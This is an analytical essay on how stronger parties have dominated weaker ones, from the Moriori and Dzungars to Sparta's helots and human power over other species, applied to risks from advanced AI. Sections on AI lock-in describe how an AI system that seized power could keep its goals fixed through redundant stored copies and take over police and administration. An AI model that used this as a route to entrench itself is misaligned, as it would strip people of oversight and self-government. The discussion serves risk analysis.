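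Amursana rebelled when the Qianlong emperor refused to make him ruler of all the western Mongols. The emperor ordered his generals to kill the men and give the women and children to other peoples as servants. Peter Perdue, in *China Marches West* (2005), reports a later Chinese historian's estimate of the fate of several hundred thousand households. About 40 per cent of the people died of smallpox, 30 per cent were killed by the army, and 20 per cent fled to Russia or the Kazakhs. If the population was 600,000, as some historians estimate, 420,000 people died in about three years. The percentages are round and the historian wrote decades afterwards, so only their general size is reliable.

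The emperor wanted to be rid of a dangerous neighbour for good. His plan did not depend on Dzungar labour, and he repopulated the region with soldiers and farmers from elsewhere. Amursana had made much the same mistake as the Tlaxcalans by relying on a stronger ally that had no reason to reward him once it had won.

### What left these peoples so exposed

The four tests of domination give different results for the four peoples.

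| People | Fighting | Refusing | Leaving | Appealing to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moriori, 1835–63 | Possible at first, but the elders forbade it | Cost the invaders some labour, which they could do without | No ocean-going boats | The Crown did not act until 1863 |
| Tasmanians, 1820s–1840s | Killed more than 200 colonists | Colonists barely used their labour | No refuge from the colony | Little help during the war; a petition in 1846 had some effect |
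| Bandanese, 1621 | Lasted a few months | The company bought slaves instead | Some escaped by boat | The English gave no effective help |
| Dzungars, 1755–58 | A large rebellion failed | The Qing did not want their labour | Perhaps a fifth escaped | Russia sheltered some but sent no army |

The "refusing" column varies least. None of the victors depended on the continued work of the people they defeated. The Moriori case is the least clear, since the invaders profited from slave labour, partly by using it to grow food to sell to ships. But they had always been able to farm for themselves, and they kept treating their slaves so badly that nearly all died.

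Isolation made things worse for the Moriori and the Tasmanians, because it left them without immunity to foreign diseases and without anywhere to run. But the Bandanese, who traded with foreign merchants, and the Dzungars, who lived among several other powers, were destroyed too. None of the four peoples had an ally that would fight for them.

The gap in force was large everywhere by the end, although the Moriori initially outnumbered their invaders. By 1830, Tasmania had about 24,000 colonists and only a few hundred Aboriginal people. Disease widened the gap in all these wars except the conquest of Banda. It would not affect a contest between humans and AI in the same way unless someone released it deliberately.

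Because these are some of the worst known cases, they cannot show how often this happens to a people in this position. They do show that victors have sometimes destroyed most of a people they could easily do without. Except for the Moriori case, they are also poor examples of total subjugation, because the victors mostly killed or removed people instead of ruling them.

### Why Sparta feared the helots

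Sparta conquered the neighbouring region of Messenia in the eighth and seventh centuries BC and made its people farm the land for Spartan masters as helots. Their harvests allowed Spartan citizens to spend their lives training for war, so Sparta could not exterminate the helots without giving up this way of life. But it could not trust them either. According to the Greek historian Herodotus, each Spartan soldier had seven helots with him at the battle of Plataea in 479 BC.

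Spartan officials reportedly declared war on the helots every year, so that Spartans could kill them without committing a religious offence. The Greek historian Thucydides writes that the Spartans once invited helots to name their bravest men and promised to free them. About 2,000 came forward, and the Spartans secretly killed them all. Some modern historians doubt this story. Others, including Richard Talbert, think the Spartans feared the helots much less than ancient writers suggest.

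The helots revolted after an earthquake in about 464 BC, and the rebels held a mountain in Messenia for years, until Sparta let them leave under a truce. Athens had sent troops to help Sparta, but the Spartans sent them home because they feared the Athenians would join the rebels. When the two cities made an alliance in 421 BC, Sparta had Athens promise to help against any slave revolt.

Sparta's arrangement lasted more than three centuries. The Messenians needed an outside army to free them, and in 369 BC, after defeating Sparta, the rival city of Thebes helped them found a state of their own. Sparta's need for the helots had kept them alive and given them some power, but it also gave Sparta a reason to hold on to them.

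### What became of the survivors

Tommy Solomon, the last person thought to have only Moriori ancestry, died on the Chatham Islands in 1933. Many New Zealanders believed that he was the last Moriori, but in the 2013 census 738 people said they were of Moriori descent, according to Te Ara. Moriori opened a cultural centre in 2005 and are reviving their language.

Moriori first filed their modern claims in 1988. In February 2020 they signed a settlement with the Crown that recognised them as the original inhabitants of the islands, as Scoop's *Crown And Moriori Sign A Deed Of Settlement* (2020) reports. The settlement included an apology, land and NZ$18 million. Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri, who descend from one of the invading tribes and have their own grievances against the Crown, initialled a draft settlement in December 2025. Descendants of both peoples now share the islands.

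People told a similar story about Truganini, an Aboriginal woman whose death in 1876 supposedly ended the Tasmanian people. Fanny Cochrane Smith, who was born in the Flinders Island settlement, outlived her by almost thirty years, had eleven children and recorded Aboriginal songs on wax cylinders. Other families descend from Aboriginal women who lived with sealers on the Bass Strait islands. The sealers had abducted many of these women. In 1995 the Tasmanian government returned several areas of land to Aboriginal people, including Oyster Cove.

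Descendants of the Bandanese refugees still speak Bandanese in two villages on the Kei Islands. Some Dzungars joined related Mongol groups in Russia. Others served in the Qing army, and their descendants live in Xinjiang among other western Mongols.

The belief that these peoples had vanished also harmed the survivors, because a government does not recognize obligations to people it thinks no longer exist. The survivors never regained most of their land, and their descendants are still small minorities in countries that other people run. But the descendants can now vote, sue and campaign, so the near-total subjugation that the Moriori suffered did not last.

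### How often states die

Statistics about war rarely include peoples without a recognised government, but political scientists have data on what happens to states. In *State Death* (2007), Tanisha Fazal defines a state's death as the formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state, so a conquered country counts as dead even if most of its people survive and keep their own laws and local rulers.

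Fazal found that 66 of the roughly 200 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000 died, about three-quarters of them violently. Others died peacefully, for example by joining a larger state. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially likely to die. Each rival might have preferred to leave the buffer alone, but had a reason to seize it first because it couldn't trust the other to stay out.

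Violent state death became rare after 1945. Fazal credits a norm against conquest, which the United States in particular supported and sometimes enforced. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a US-led coalition drove it out within seven months. Powerful states still invaded weaker ones, but they became more likely to replace a hostile government than to abolish the country. Dan Altman (2020) found that states also continued to seize small pieces of territory, which was less likely to provoke a large war.

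Other possible explanations are that nuclear weapons made some wars too dangerous and that land now contributes less to a country's wealth. If Fazal is right, small states are safe largely because strong states are willing to enforce the norm against conquest, and Russia's attempt to conquer Ukraine has tested that willingness. The same norm would help people against an AI system only if someone strong enough to enforce it remained.

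Fazal's figures are also a poor measure of total subjugation, because a state could count as dead without its people being powerless. Many dead states came back, including Poland and the Baltic states, because their people had kept a language, a memory of independence and often a government in exile.

### Why totalitarian rule did not last

Totalitarian governments tried to control nearly everything their people did, so how they ended is evidence about how long extreme domination can last. In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, eds., 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether it was inevitable or lucky that Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Maoist China did not stay totalitarian for long. By the estimates he uses, the three regimes together killed more than 100 million civilians.

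Caplan thought totalitarian regimes ended mostly by luck. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and only defeat in war removed him. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was secure even while millions of their people starved. Conditions were much better when reform began than they had been during the famines. Caplan concluded that new leaders changed course because they no longer wanted to accept the consequences of the old policies, even though they could have continued them.

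On this account, succession was the main weakness. After winning the struggle to succeed Stalin, Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers and told party members that Stalin had been a tyrant. In China, Deng Xiaoping replaced much of Mao's system within a few years. Gorbachev's modest reforms got out of control, and Caplan thought the Soviet leadership could have prevented this by considering only hardliners for his job.

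Foreign rivals made succession more dangerous. Senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and many lost faith in their own system. A regime could shield its future leaders from such influences by closing its borders, as Albania did. But it would then learn little from the rest of the world and fall behind, until a neighbour could overthrow it at little risk. Caplan wrote on the blog Econlib (2005) that the danger lay in any technology that solves the problem of succession, together with any movement towards world government. A worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate safely because it would have no rivals to fall behind.

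Caplan thought better surveillance would make less difference than people expect, because these states already controlled their populations well. Their leaders had more to fear from secret doubters inside the party. Brain scans or genetic tests might expose those doubters, and if leaders lived longer, a regime might not have to choose a successor. Caplan suggested that Stalin might still be in power if medicine could have kept him healthy.

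Caplan admitted that he had very few cases, since the communist governments of eastern Europe fell together and count as roughly one. He also gave ordinary people little credit for their fall. The Polish trade union Solidarity had about ten million members in 1981, and millions joined strikes and protests against communist governments in 1989. Gorbachev's refusal to send troops made it much easier for these movements to succeed, but his refusal would have mattered less without them.

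North Korea fits the theory less well. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice since 1994 without softening its rule, and the regime has survived even though the country has fallen far behind South Korea. Nuclear weapons and help from China partly explain this. Dynasties can therefore sometimes manage succession without new technology, and a poor, isolated regime can survive if it can threaten its enemies or find a protector.

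Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of countries did not fall, and at 25 per cent if only one country remained. These are guesses, as he said, but the 250-fold difference shows how much he relied on foreign rivals as a check on totalitarianism.

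### How AI could make domination permanent

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could remove the weaknesses that ended earlier regimes. They consider an institution run by AI that can do everything relevant at least as well as people. They think it could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

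An AI institution's first advantage over a dictator would be that it need never die. A dictator has to trust an heir whose mind he cannot inspect, whereas the founders of an AI institution could store the exact software they wanted in charge. If a later version behaved differently, the institution could restore the original, and it could consult an untouched copy in situations the founders had not imagined. The software could also do the work of soldiers, police and officials, so a reformer would have no doubting colleagues to recruit.

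Engineers protect stored information from accidental damage by keeping several copies, comparing them regularly and replacing any that differ from the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of corruption in a year, failures are independent, and the institution repairs the copies every year. The original is lost if most of the copies fail in the same year.

| Copies | Chance of loss in one year | Chance of loss within a million years |
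|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Almost certain |
| 3 | About 1 in 3,400 | Almost certain |
| 7 | About 1 in 2.9 million | About 29 per cent |
| 15 | About 1 in 1.7 trillion | Less than 1 in a million |

Twelve more copies thus make an almost certain loss very unlikely. No royal family or party committee has had comparable protection against change.

If the institution controlled the whole world, it would have no foreign rivals to threaten it. Finnveden and his co-authors assume such control from the start, so they discuss what could follow a takeover and say little about how likely one is. Caplan doubted that one country could use a breakthrough in AI to dominate the others, because modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly. Davidson's argument about one country outgrowing the rest of the world suggests how a leading country might dominate the others if it could keep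 its technology to itself.

The argument applies to misaligned AI as well as to human tyrants. A system that had seized power to pursue its own goals would have the same reason to preserve those goals, since a successor with different ones might undo its work. Unlike a human dictator, it would not have to trust that someone else's software shared its aims.

Stephen Clare (2024), in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, likewise suggests that a regime could solve succession by giving its ideology to a lasting AI system. But he thinks it unlikely that one totalitarian power would dominate the world. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that published his article, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent in a highly simplified estimate. This is lower than Caplan's figure, though the two do not measure exactly the same thing.

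### Whether such a system would really stay the same

The calculation about copies assumes that they fail independently. If they all share a design flaw, they will go wrong in the same way and still agree with one another. If such a flaw causes a failure once every 10,000 years on average, the institution will probably fail long before a million years are up, whether it keeps fifteen copies or fifteen thousand. It could reduce the danger by using several different designs that check one another, but it would then have to decide what to do when they disagreed.

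Preserving instructions is also easier than preserving what they mean. Americans still have the text of their eighteenth-century constitution, but judges now apply it to telephones and aircraft, and their interpretation of it has changed a great deal. An AI institution could ask the stored original what it would want, but the original might never have considered anything like the question, and its answer might depend on how a later system described the facts. Small choices of this kind could move the institution far from its founders' intentions even if the stored copy had no errors.

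Another objection is that a ruler with fixed goals might eventually lose to people who keep looking for weaknesses, just as a predator that cannot adapt goes hungry when its prey evolve new ways to escape. But a system can change its methods without changing its goals. A chess program adjusts its moves to its opponent's, but its goal is always to win. The objection is stronger against a system that has to redesign itself to stay ahead, because each redesign might alter its goals too. If it forbids such changes, it can't repair faults that its makers missed.

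Finnveden and his co-authors could reply that an institution with no rivals would have centuries to test every change before adopting it. This is a good answer for mistakes that show up in tests. But there is little evidence about the mistakes that tests would miss, because no one has ever run a complex system for even a thousand years without outside help.

The failure of a ruling AI system would free people only if some were still alive and able to govern themselves. A hundred Moriori were still alive when the Crown finally acted, and they remembered who they were and what they had lost. After a thousand years under a system that ran their farms, power stations and hospitals, people might depend on it so heavily that its collapse would kill many of them.

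## What human power over other species shows

Humans control gorillas more completely than any government has controlled a people. People decide whether a forest becomes a park or a farm, and gorillas have no influence over the decision. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses gorillas to warn about advanced AI. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to the line that led to humans, whose abilities now leave gorillas at their mercy. "Their species has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow," Russell says in the NZ Herald. He calls this the gorilla problem and, according to The Next Web, asks whether humans could keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines.

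People endangered gorillas without setting out to, by hunting them for meat and clearing their forests for farms and mines. In the Virunga mountains of central Africa, the number of mountain gorillas rose from about 250 in 1981 to just over 600 in 2016, mainly because rangers guarded them and tourists paid to see them. The recovery depended on people's interest in gorillas, and the gorillas could do nothing to ensure that interest.

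### The second species argument

The AI researcher Richard Ngo developed the comparison into what he called the second species argument in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). The argument has four premises: people will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves; those systems will pursue large-scale goals on their own; those goals will conflict with human ones; and such systems, if built, would gain control of humanity's future. The gorilla example supports only the last premise and is not evidence about what goals AI systems will have.

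*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) calls the comparison with other species "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled what happens to mice, so an advantage in intelligence is not enough by itself to give one species control over another. The advantage may have to be very large, or of a particular kind.

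He thinks another difference matters more. Chimpanzees did not steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI. They may not control it well enough, though. Evolution is a discouraging example because it selected human ancestors for having many surviving children, and their descendants still invented contraception.

Carlsmith still regards building much more intelligent agents as playing with fire, partly because the gap in intelligence between them and humans could become enormous. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern chip runs about two billion cycles in that time. A computer can also fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. These figures compare hardware and don't measure how much better a machine would think, but they make it unlikely that human ability is anywhere near the limit.

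### Intelligence, culture and numbers

A lone human without tools or training might do worse than a chimpanzee in many places. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived comfortably. The Yandruwandha gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern that can be poisonous unless prepared properly. The explorers then made their own, probably left out steps they had never learned, and died while eating plenty of it. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

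The anthropologist Joseph Henrich tells this story in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) to argue that people owe their power mainly to knowledge that earlier generations built up. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) found evidence for this when they gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged about two and a half. Both groups got 68 per cent right on physical problems, such as tracking a hidden reward. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following a gesture, the children got 74 per cent right and the chimpanzees 36 per cent. The early difference was therefore in learning from others, though the children may have been helped by having human experimenters, and older children would have done better than the chimpanzees on the physical problems too.

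Culture also depends on population size, because a larger population has more people to invent things and remember them. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island societies before industrial technology arrived. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Ten societies are a small sample, but the pattern would help explain why people with brains much like ours had little effect on the planet for most of their history.

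If culture and numbers explain most of human dominance, a single brilliant machine's position would be less like humanity's over gorillas and more like Burke's at Cooper Creek. But AI systems could acquire both culture and numbers much faster than early humans did, and Ngo lists copying and cultural learning among the routes from human-level AI to something far more capable. The bigger difference is that people would face AI with armies, laws and science, while gorillas had nothing comparable when humans appeared.

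### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals are a closer parallel, since their brains were about as large as those of modern humans. They made complex tools, controlled fire and lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years. Thomas Higham and colleagues (2014) estimated from dated remains that Neanderthals disappeared from Europe about 40,000 years ago, after sharing the continent with modern humans for 2,600 to 5,400 years.

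Modern humans did not prevail everywhere at once. At Mandrin Cave in southern France, Ludovic Slimak and colleagues (2022) found signs that a group of modern humans arrived about 54,000 years ago and soon vanished, and that Neanderthals then lived there again.

Modern humans and Neanderthals also had children together. Leonardo Iasi and colleagues (2024) compared the genomes of ancient and living people and dated most of the interbreeding that left a trace in people today to between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago. Most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa get between 1 and 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals. Neanderthals had also received genes from modern humans during earlier encounters. After allowing for those genes, Liming Li and colleagues (2024) reduced their estimate of the Neanderthals' breeding population from about 3,400 to 2,400.

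The Neanderthal population was so small that it may have died out without a superior rival. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2019) showed in a computer model that inbreeding and bad luck could have been enough. Other researchers still think modern humans had better social networks, better tools or some mental advantage. The evidence fits a larger population gradually replacing and partly absorbing a smaller one at least as well as it fits a cleverer species winning. That explanation is still worrying, because AI systems could soon outnumber people. Humans also couldn't be absorbed in the same way, because they can't have children with AI systems.

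### Hume on creatures too weak to resent us

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were so much weaker in body and mind that they could never make anyone feel their resentment. He thought humaneness would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not apply to them, and they could not own anything. He wrote, "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." Like Simmel after him, he did not think such a relation counted as society.

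The conclusion follows from Hume's theory of what justice is for. People respect one another's property because each is better off if everyone does. A party that can take whatever it likes without risk gains nothing from such a rule. Hume thought humans were plainly in this position towards animals. He added that Europeans had been tempted to imagine themselves in the same position towards Native Americans, and that this belief was enough to make them abandon justice and even humanity in dealing with them.

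If Hume was right, people who could no longer hurt or help an AI system would have to rely on its kindness. Many philosophers reject his account because it seems to exclude from justice babies and severely disabled people, who cannot retaliate either. Even if these philosophers are right about what justice requires, as they may well be, Hume's account could still predict fairly well how the strong treat the weak when nothing restrains them.

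### How humans have used their power

The weight of the world's mammals roughly shows how humans have affected other species. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo (2018) estimated it in *The Biomass Distribution on Earth* by counting the carbon in living bodies.

| Mammals | Carbon, in millions of tonnes | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock | 100 | 60% |
| Humans | 60 | 36% |
| Wild mammals, including whales | 7 | 4% |

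The figure for wild mammals is the least certain, but people would outweigh them even if the true figure were several times higher. Much of the change is recent. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues (2025) estimated that in 1850 wild mammals weighed roughly 200 million tonnes, about the same as humans and their domestic mammals combined. Since then, the combined weight of humans and domestic mammals has grown to about 1,100 million tonnes, while that of wild mammals has fallen by more than half.

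Humans may have started to wipe out large animals long before they farmed. About 50,000 years ago there were 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing more than a tonne, including mammoths and giant ground sloths, and only 11 are left. Some researchers blame humans because the extinctions came at different times in different places, often after people arrived, and because most of these species had survived earlier swings between warm and cold. Others blame the climate, since North America was warming and cooling sharply when its mammoths died out. Mathew Stewart and colleagues (2021) found that the decline of large animals there followed changes in temperature more closely than changes in human numbers. Archaeologists have also found only about fifteen convincing kill sites on that continent, covering five of the more than thirty kinds of large mammal that vanished.

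A shortage of kill sites is weaker evidence against overhunting than it looks, because large animals breed so slowly that even light hunting can wipe them out. Suppose a region has 1,000 mammoths, and births exceed natural deaths by 2 per cent of the population each year. If hunters kill 20 a year, the population stays the same size. If they kill 30, it shrinks by only 10 in the first year, but a smaller population has fewer calves, so the decline speeds up and the last mammoth dies after about 55 years. The hunters might not notice the decline until near the end.

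Humans were clearly the cause in New Zealand, where Polynesian settlers arrived around 1300 and killed off the moa, a group of giant flightless birds, within about 150 years. Richard Holdaway and colleagues (2014) estimated that no more than about 2,000 people lived there at the time. Many researchers now think humans were also the main cause of the extinctions on the continents overall, and that changes in climate made some species easier to wipe out. North America is still the most disputed case.

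### Mutual benefit, avoidance and indifference

Most species have fared better than the moa. The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez uses this to argue for optimism in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* He thinks that relations between powerful agents with different goals usually settle into cooperation, avoidance or indifference. EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023) lists the essay as *Cooperation, Avoidance, and Indifference* and dates it to December 2022.

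Brennan-Marquez's example of cooperation between natural enemies is the Ethiopian wolf, which hunts rodents among herds of gelada monkeys and leaves the young monkeys alone. Humans have reasons to look after bees, which pollinate crops. Swimmers avoid jellyfish because moving away is easier than fighting them, and people ignore most plankton. Brennan-Marquez thinks AI might treat people much as people treat plankton, and that this becomes more likely the further AI gets ahead of humans.

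He put numbers on the idea by guessing how a much more capable new species usually relates to an existing one.

| Goals of AI and humans | Chance | Chance of catastrophe in that case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| In direct conflict | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Unrelated | 70% | 3% | 2.1% |

The total is a little over 8 per cent, although he gave it as about 9. In his sum he used 50 per cent for the risk from direct conflict instead of the 25 per cent he had argued for, which would make the total nearly 15. He later dropped the figures, and the argument doesn't depend on them, but they make it easy to see which assumption matters most.

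The total is low because it counts every species equally. An obscure deep-sea worm counts for as much as the chimpanzee, and there are many species of deep-sea worm. Unlike the worms, humans occupy land, use electricity and own computers, all of which an AI system might want. Large plant-eating mammals also lived where humans wanted to live, and 46 of the 57 species (81 per cent) have disappeared. Using 81 per cent in the table instead of 3 per cent raises the total from 8 to 63. Mammoths are an unfair comparison too, since people ate them and AI systems won't eat people. But there is no rule for choosing which animals to count, and the total depends almost entirely on that choice.

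A count of existing relations also leaves out the species that humans have already destroyed, since humans no longer have any relation with them.

Brennan-Marquez admits that indifference can be destructive, since humans clear rainforests without having anything against the plants and animals there. He imagines one AI system whose goal is to turn the Earth into a perfect sphere for an experiment, which would be fatal to humanity, and another whose only goal is to master Go, which people might never notice. The danger depends partly on a system's goals, as these examples suggest, but also on its strength, because a stronger agent reaches further in pursuit of the same goals. People had no interest in the orange roughy, a fish that lives up to a mile deep, and that indifference protected it until trawlers became able to reach it in the 1970s. New Zealand had to close one of its main roughy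 fisheries in 2000 because so few fish were left.

He is more convincing when he says that being able to eliminate someone is not a reason to do it. Greater ability makes it easier both to avoid a rival and to destroy one, so we can't tell from ability alone which will be easier. But he infers from this that the odds should stay about the same as in nature, and not knowing which way they would move is a poor reason to think they won't move.

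Brennan-Marquez's argument, even if it works, is mostly about survival. He notes that people may feel subordinate if a stronger party leaves them alone only because it chooses to, and he links this to the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that freedom requires more than a lenient master. Plankton are not under anyone's rule, but they could not resist if humans decided to rule them.

### Why people don't trade with ants

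People who doubt that AI would cooperate with humans sometimes point out that humans don't trade with ants. In "We Don't Trade with Ants," Katja Grace (2023) of AI Impacts disputes the usual explanation, which is that ants have nothing people want or that people could simply take it. She argues that ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, driving other insects off crops or looking for leaks behind walls. People can't force ants to do this work, and killing them would yield only some dirt and a few crumbs.

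Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and she raises the payment to $5 to make the job attractive. Meat ants can strip a small carcass at about 70 grams a day, which is more than the 50 grams or so of crumbs she guesses a small cafeteria drops. The ants could therefore keep the floor clean for $5 a day, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour. The estimate is very rough, and cleaning floors is among the jobs where ants have the least advantage over people.

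The deal never happens because nobody can explain it to the ants, and even then they might not remember it or keep to it. If people could give ants even a message as simple as "leave the house or be killed", people would save the cost of poison and the ants would live. AI systems and people can already talk to each other.

The greater honeyguide, a wild African bird, provides some support for Grace's argument. It leads people to bees' nests and eats the wax after they take the honey. Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues (2016) found that honey-hunters in Mozambique who gave their traditional call found a nest on 54 per cent of searches, compared with 17 per cent when they made other sounds. A simple signal is enough for both sides to gain, even though the bird has far less power than the people. In some parts of Africa where people can now buy sugar, they have largely stopped following the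 birds.

Grace accepts that ants can do many things people can't, and that people may eventually have no such advantage over AI. She expects people to remain useful in some niches for a while. In the EA Forum discussion of *We don't trade with ants*, Rob Bensinger replied that human bodies are the best possible tool for very few goals, so an AI system that kept people only for their usefulness would eventually phase them out. Another commenter answered that AI cannot yet do anything without people, and that nobody had explained to him how it would escape this dependence. Both could be right, since the commenter was describing current AI and Bensinger was describing the long run.

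Being able to communicate does not protect a species from a cheaper substitute. Horses follow instructions well, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, as tractors, lorries and cars took over their work. Numbers later recovered somewhat because people like to ride. Communication does not always lead to trade either. Dogs understand much of what their owners want, but people bred wolves into animals that were eager to please instead of bargaining with them.

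A commenter posting as Robin in the same discussion mentioned the monkeys at a temple in Bali that steal tourists' belongings and return them for food. The monkeys can bargain because they hold glasses and phones that the tourists want back, and the tourists can't easily catch them. Such bargaining requires a way to communicate and something the other side cannot simply take.

### Whether domestication is a mutual benefit

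Robin also called domestication a kind of trade with an animal's genes over many generations, even if the individual animals have worse lives because of it. Biologists usually judge mutual benefit by whether each side leaves more descendants, and by that measure few species have done better than the chicken. More than 25 billion are alive at any time, far more than the wild junglefowl they descend from. There are about 1.5 billion cattle, while the last known aurochs, their wild ancestor, died in Poland in 1627.

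Farmers have bred meat chickens to grow so fast that many have trouble walking, and they slaughter most of them at about six weeks old, although a junglefowl can live for years. Many laying hens spend their lives in cages. Chickens are a great success by number of descendants, even though an individual bird's life may not be worth living. Similarly, if an AI system kept 20 billion people in small rooms, the human population would be larger than it is today, but those people's lives might not be worth living.

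Brennan-Marquez suggests that AI might "farm" humans without this being a catastrophe. He cites the Bengal cat as an animal that seems to have gained from domestication because it no longer has to look for food. The Bengal is an odd choice because breeders created it in the twentieth century by crossing domestic cats with wild leopard cats, so the breed never lived in the wild. But many pet cats live well, and people keep them for company, not meat. He also cites bees, which are a better example but only partly support his suggestion. Beekeepers look after the honeybee because it is useful to them, but the rusty patched bumblebee, which also pollinates crops, has disappeared from most of its range in North America.

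Domestication also tends to leave animals unable to live any other way. The domestic silk moth can no longer fly, and would soon die out in the wild. By the four tests of domination, a caged hen has little protection. It cannot fight or leave, the farmer can replace it if it stops laying, and it depends on humans to appeal on its behalf, as campaigners did when they persuaded the European Union to ban the barest cages from 2012. People under the control of AI would need similar allies among the AI systems.

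### When one side changes faster

Wild animals can survive alongside dangerous predators for millions of years because both sides evolve. The slowest impalas get eaten, so the next generation is a little quicker. The slowest cheetahs then go hungry, so the next generation of cheetahs is quicker too. Alan Wilson and colleagues (2018) found that the muscles of lions and cheetahs in Botswana were about 20 per cent more powerful than those of the zebras and impalas they hunted, yet the prey often escaped by running at moderate speed and turning at the last moment. Neither side stays ahead for long, because each can improve only from one generation to the next.

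Humans broke this pattern because they can improve a weapon within a lifetime and teach others to use it. Suppose hunters and prey both begin with a strength of 100. The hunters improve by 1 per cent a year, and the prey by 1 per cent in each generation of 20 years. After two centuries the hunters' strength is about 730 and the prey's is about 110, so the prey's evolution has made almost no difference.

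Some animals have adapted even to guns. During Mozambique's civil war, from 1977 to 1992, soldiers and poachers killed around nine-tenths of the elephants in Gorongosa for ivory and meat. Shane Campbell-Staton and colleagues (2021) found that the share of females born without tusks rose from about 18 per cent to 51 per cent, because poachers had less reason to shoot tuskless elephants. This was fast evolution for elephants, but it took the deaths of nearly the whole herd. The same process may explain why Africa lost fewer of its large mammals than Australia or the Americas did. African animals had lived beside early humans while human hunting slowly improved, whereas animals elsewhere first met humans who were already skilled hunters.

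To defend themselves against AI, people can pass laws, fix faulty computers and use one AI system to watch another, all of which are faster than evolving a defense. But a new law takes years, and an AI system that could improve itself might change many times before the law took effect. People are in the best position while they still decide which systems to train further, because they are then more like dog breeders than prey. Even then, an AI system's goals are much harder to see than a dog's temper.

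## Whether a stronger party would choose to subjugate a weaker one

Even the winner of a war loses soldiers, money and time, so a stronger side can often get more from a threat than from an attack. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) mentions that Carthage avoided a war with Rome in 238 BC by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents. Rome got a large island without fighting, and Carthage survived for another 92 years.

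In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why two sides ever fight instead of making a deal. If war wastes resources, both should do better by agreeing in advance to roughly what the war would decide. He treated war as a lottery in which both sides lose something whatever the outcome. Suppose side A wins with probability p, and fighting causes losses of cA to A and cB to B, measured as fractions of the prize. A prefers any share above p − cA to war, and B prefers war only if A demands more than p + cB. The gap between these limits equals the two sides' combined losses, so there is always room for a deal.

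Fearon assumed that the two sides can divide the prize and that neither enjoys gambling. He thought few disputes were indivisible, because states can add money to a deal or settle several issues together. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, for example.

### Peace on the stronger side's terms

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the stronger side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and each side would lose 10 in a war, whoever won. The stronger side can expect 90 − 10 = 80 from fighting, so it accepts any share above 80. The weaker side can expect 10 − 10 = 0, so it accepts any share. Peace is possible, but it leaves the weaker side with at most 20, and it might get almost nothing if it bargains poorly.

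Half of the 20 that the weaker side could hope for comes from its small chance of winning, and the other half from the losses it can impose on its opponent. Its own losses don't improve the deal, so the most it could hope for would still be 20 if the war would inflict losses of 50 on it instead of 10. This fits Emerson's view that a party's power depends on what the other side stands to lose.

The weaker side's best possible deal gets worse as its opponent becomes surer of winning and loses less by fighting.

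| Stronger side's chance of winning | Its cost of fighting | Least it will accept | Most the weaker side can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| 95% | 5 | 90 | 10 |
| 99% | 1 | 98 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 99.8 | 0.2 |

In every row, there is a deal that both sides prefer to war, but that deal can still leave the weaker side subjugated. The two sides may be bargaining over the weaker side's land, its labour and its right to govern itself. A people that gives up all of these to avoid a hopeless war may have made the best deal available.

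A tiny share could still be worth a lot. If AI made the world economy a thousand times larger, 0.2 per cent of it would be twice the size of today's world economy. But people could not insist on even that much once AI systems could take it without losing anything.

The stronger side may also place little value on the prize. Fearon measured the cost of war relative to the value of winning, so a side that values the prize at only 10 won't fight a war that costs 10, even if it is sure to win. This is the strongest argument for expecting the indifference Brennan-Marquez predicted. It applies to an AI system that has little use for the Earth, but not to one that can always use more material and energy.

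A stronger side might also attack people who own nothing it wants, because guarding against them is expensive. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, adds this cost to the model. Suppose some land yields 100 a year and each side spends 15 a year on weapons to deter the other, which leaves 70 to divide between them. A war would permanently reduce the yield to 80, but the winner would no longer need weapons and could keep all of it. The two sides' expected gains from war then add up to about 80, more than the 70 they divide in peace, so at least one of them expects to do better by fighting.

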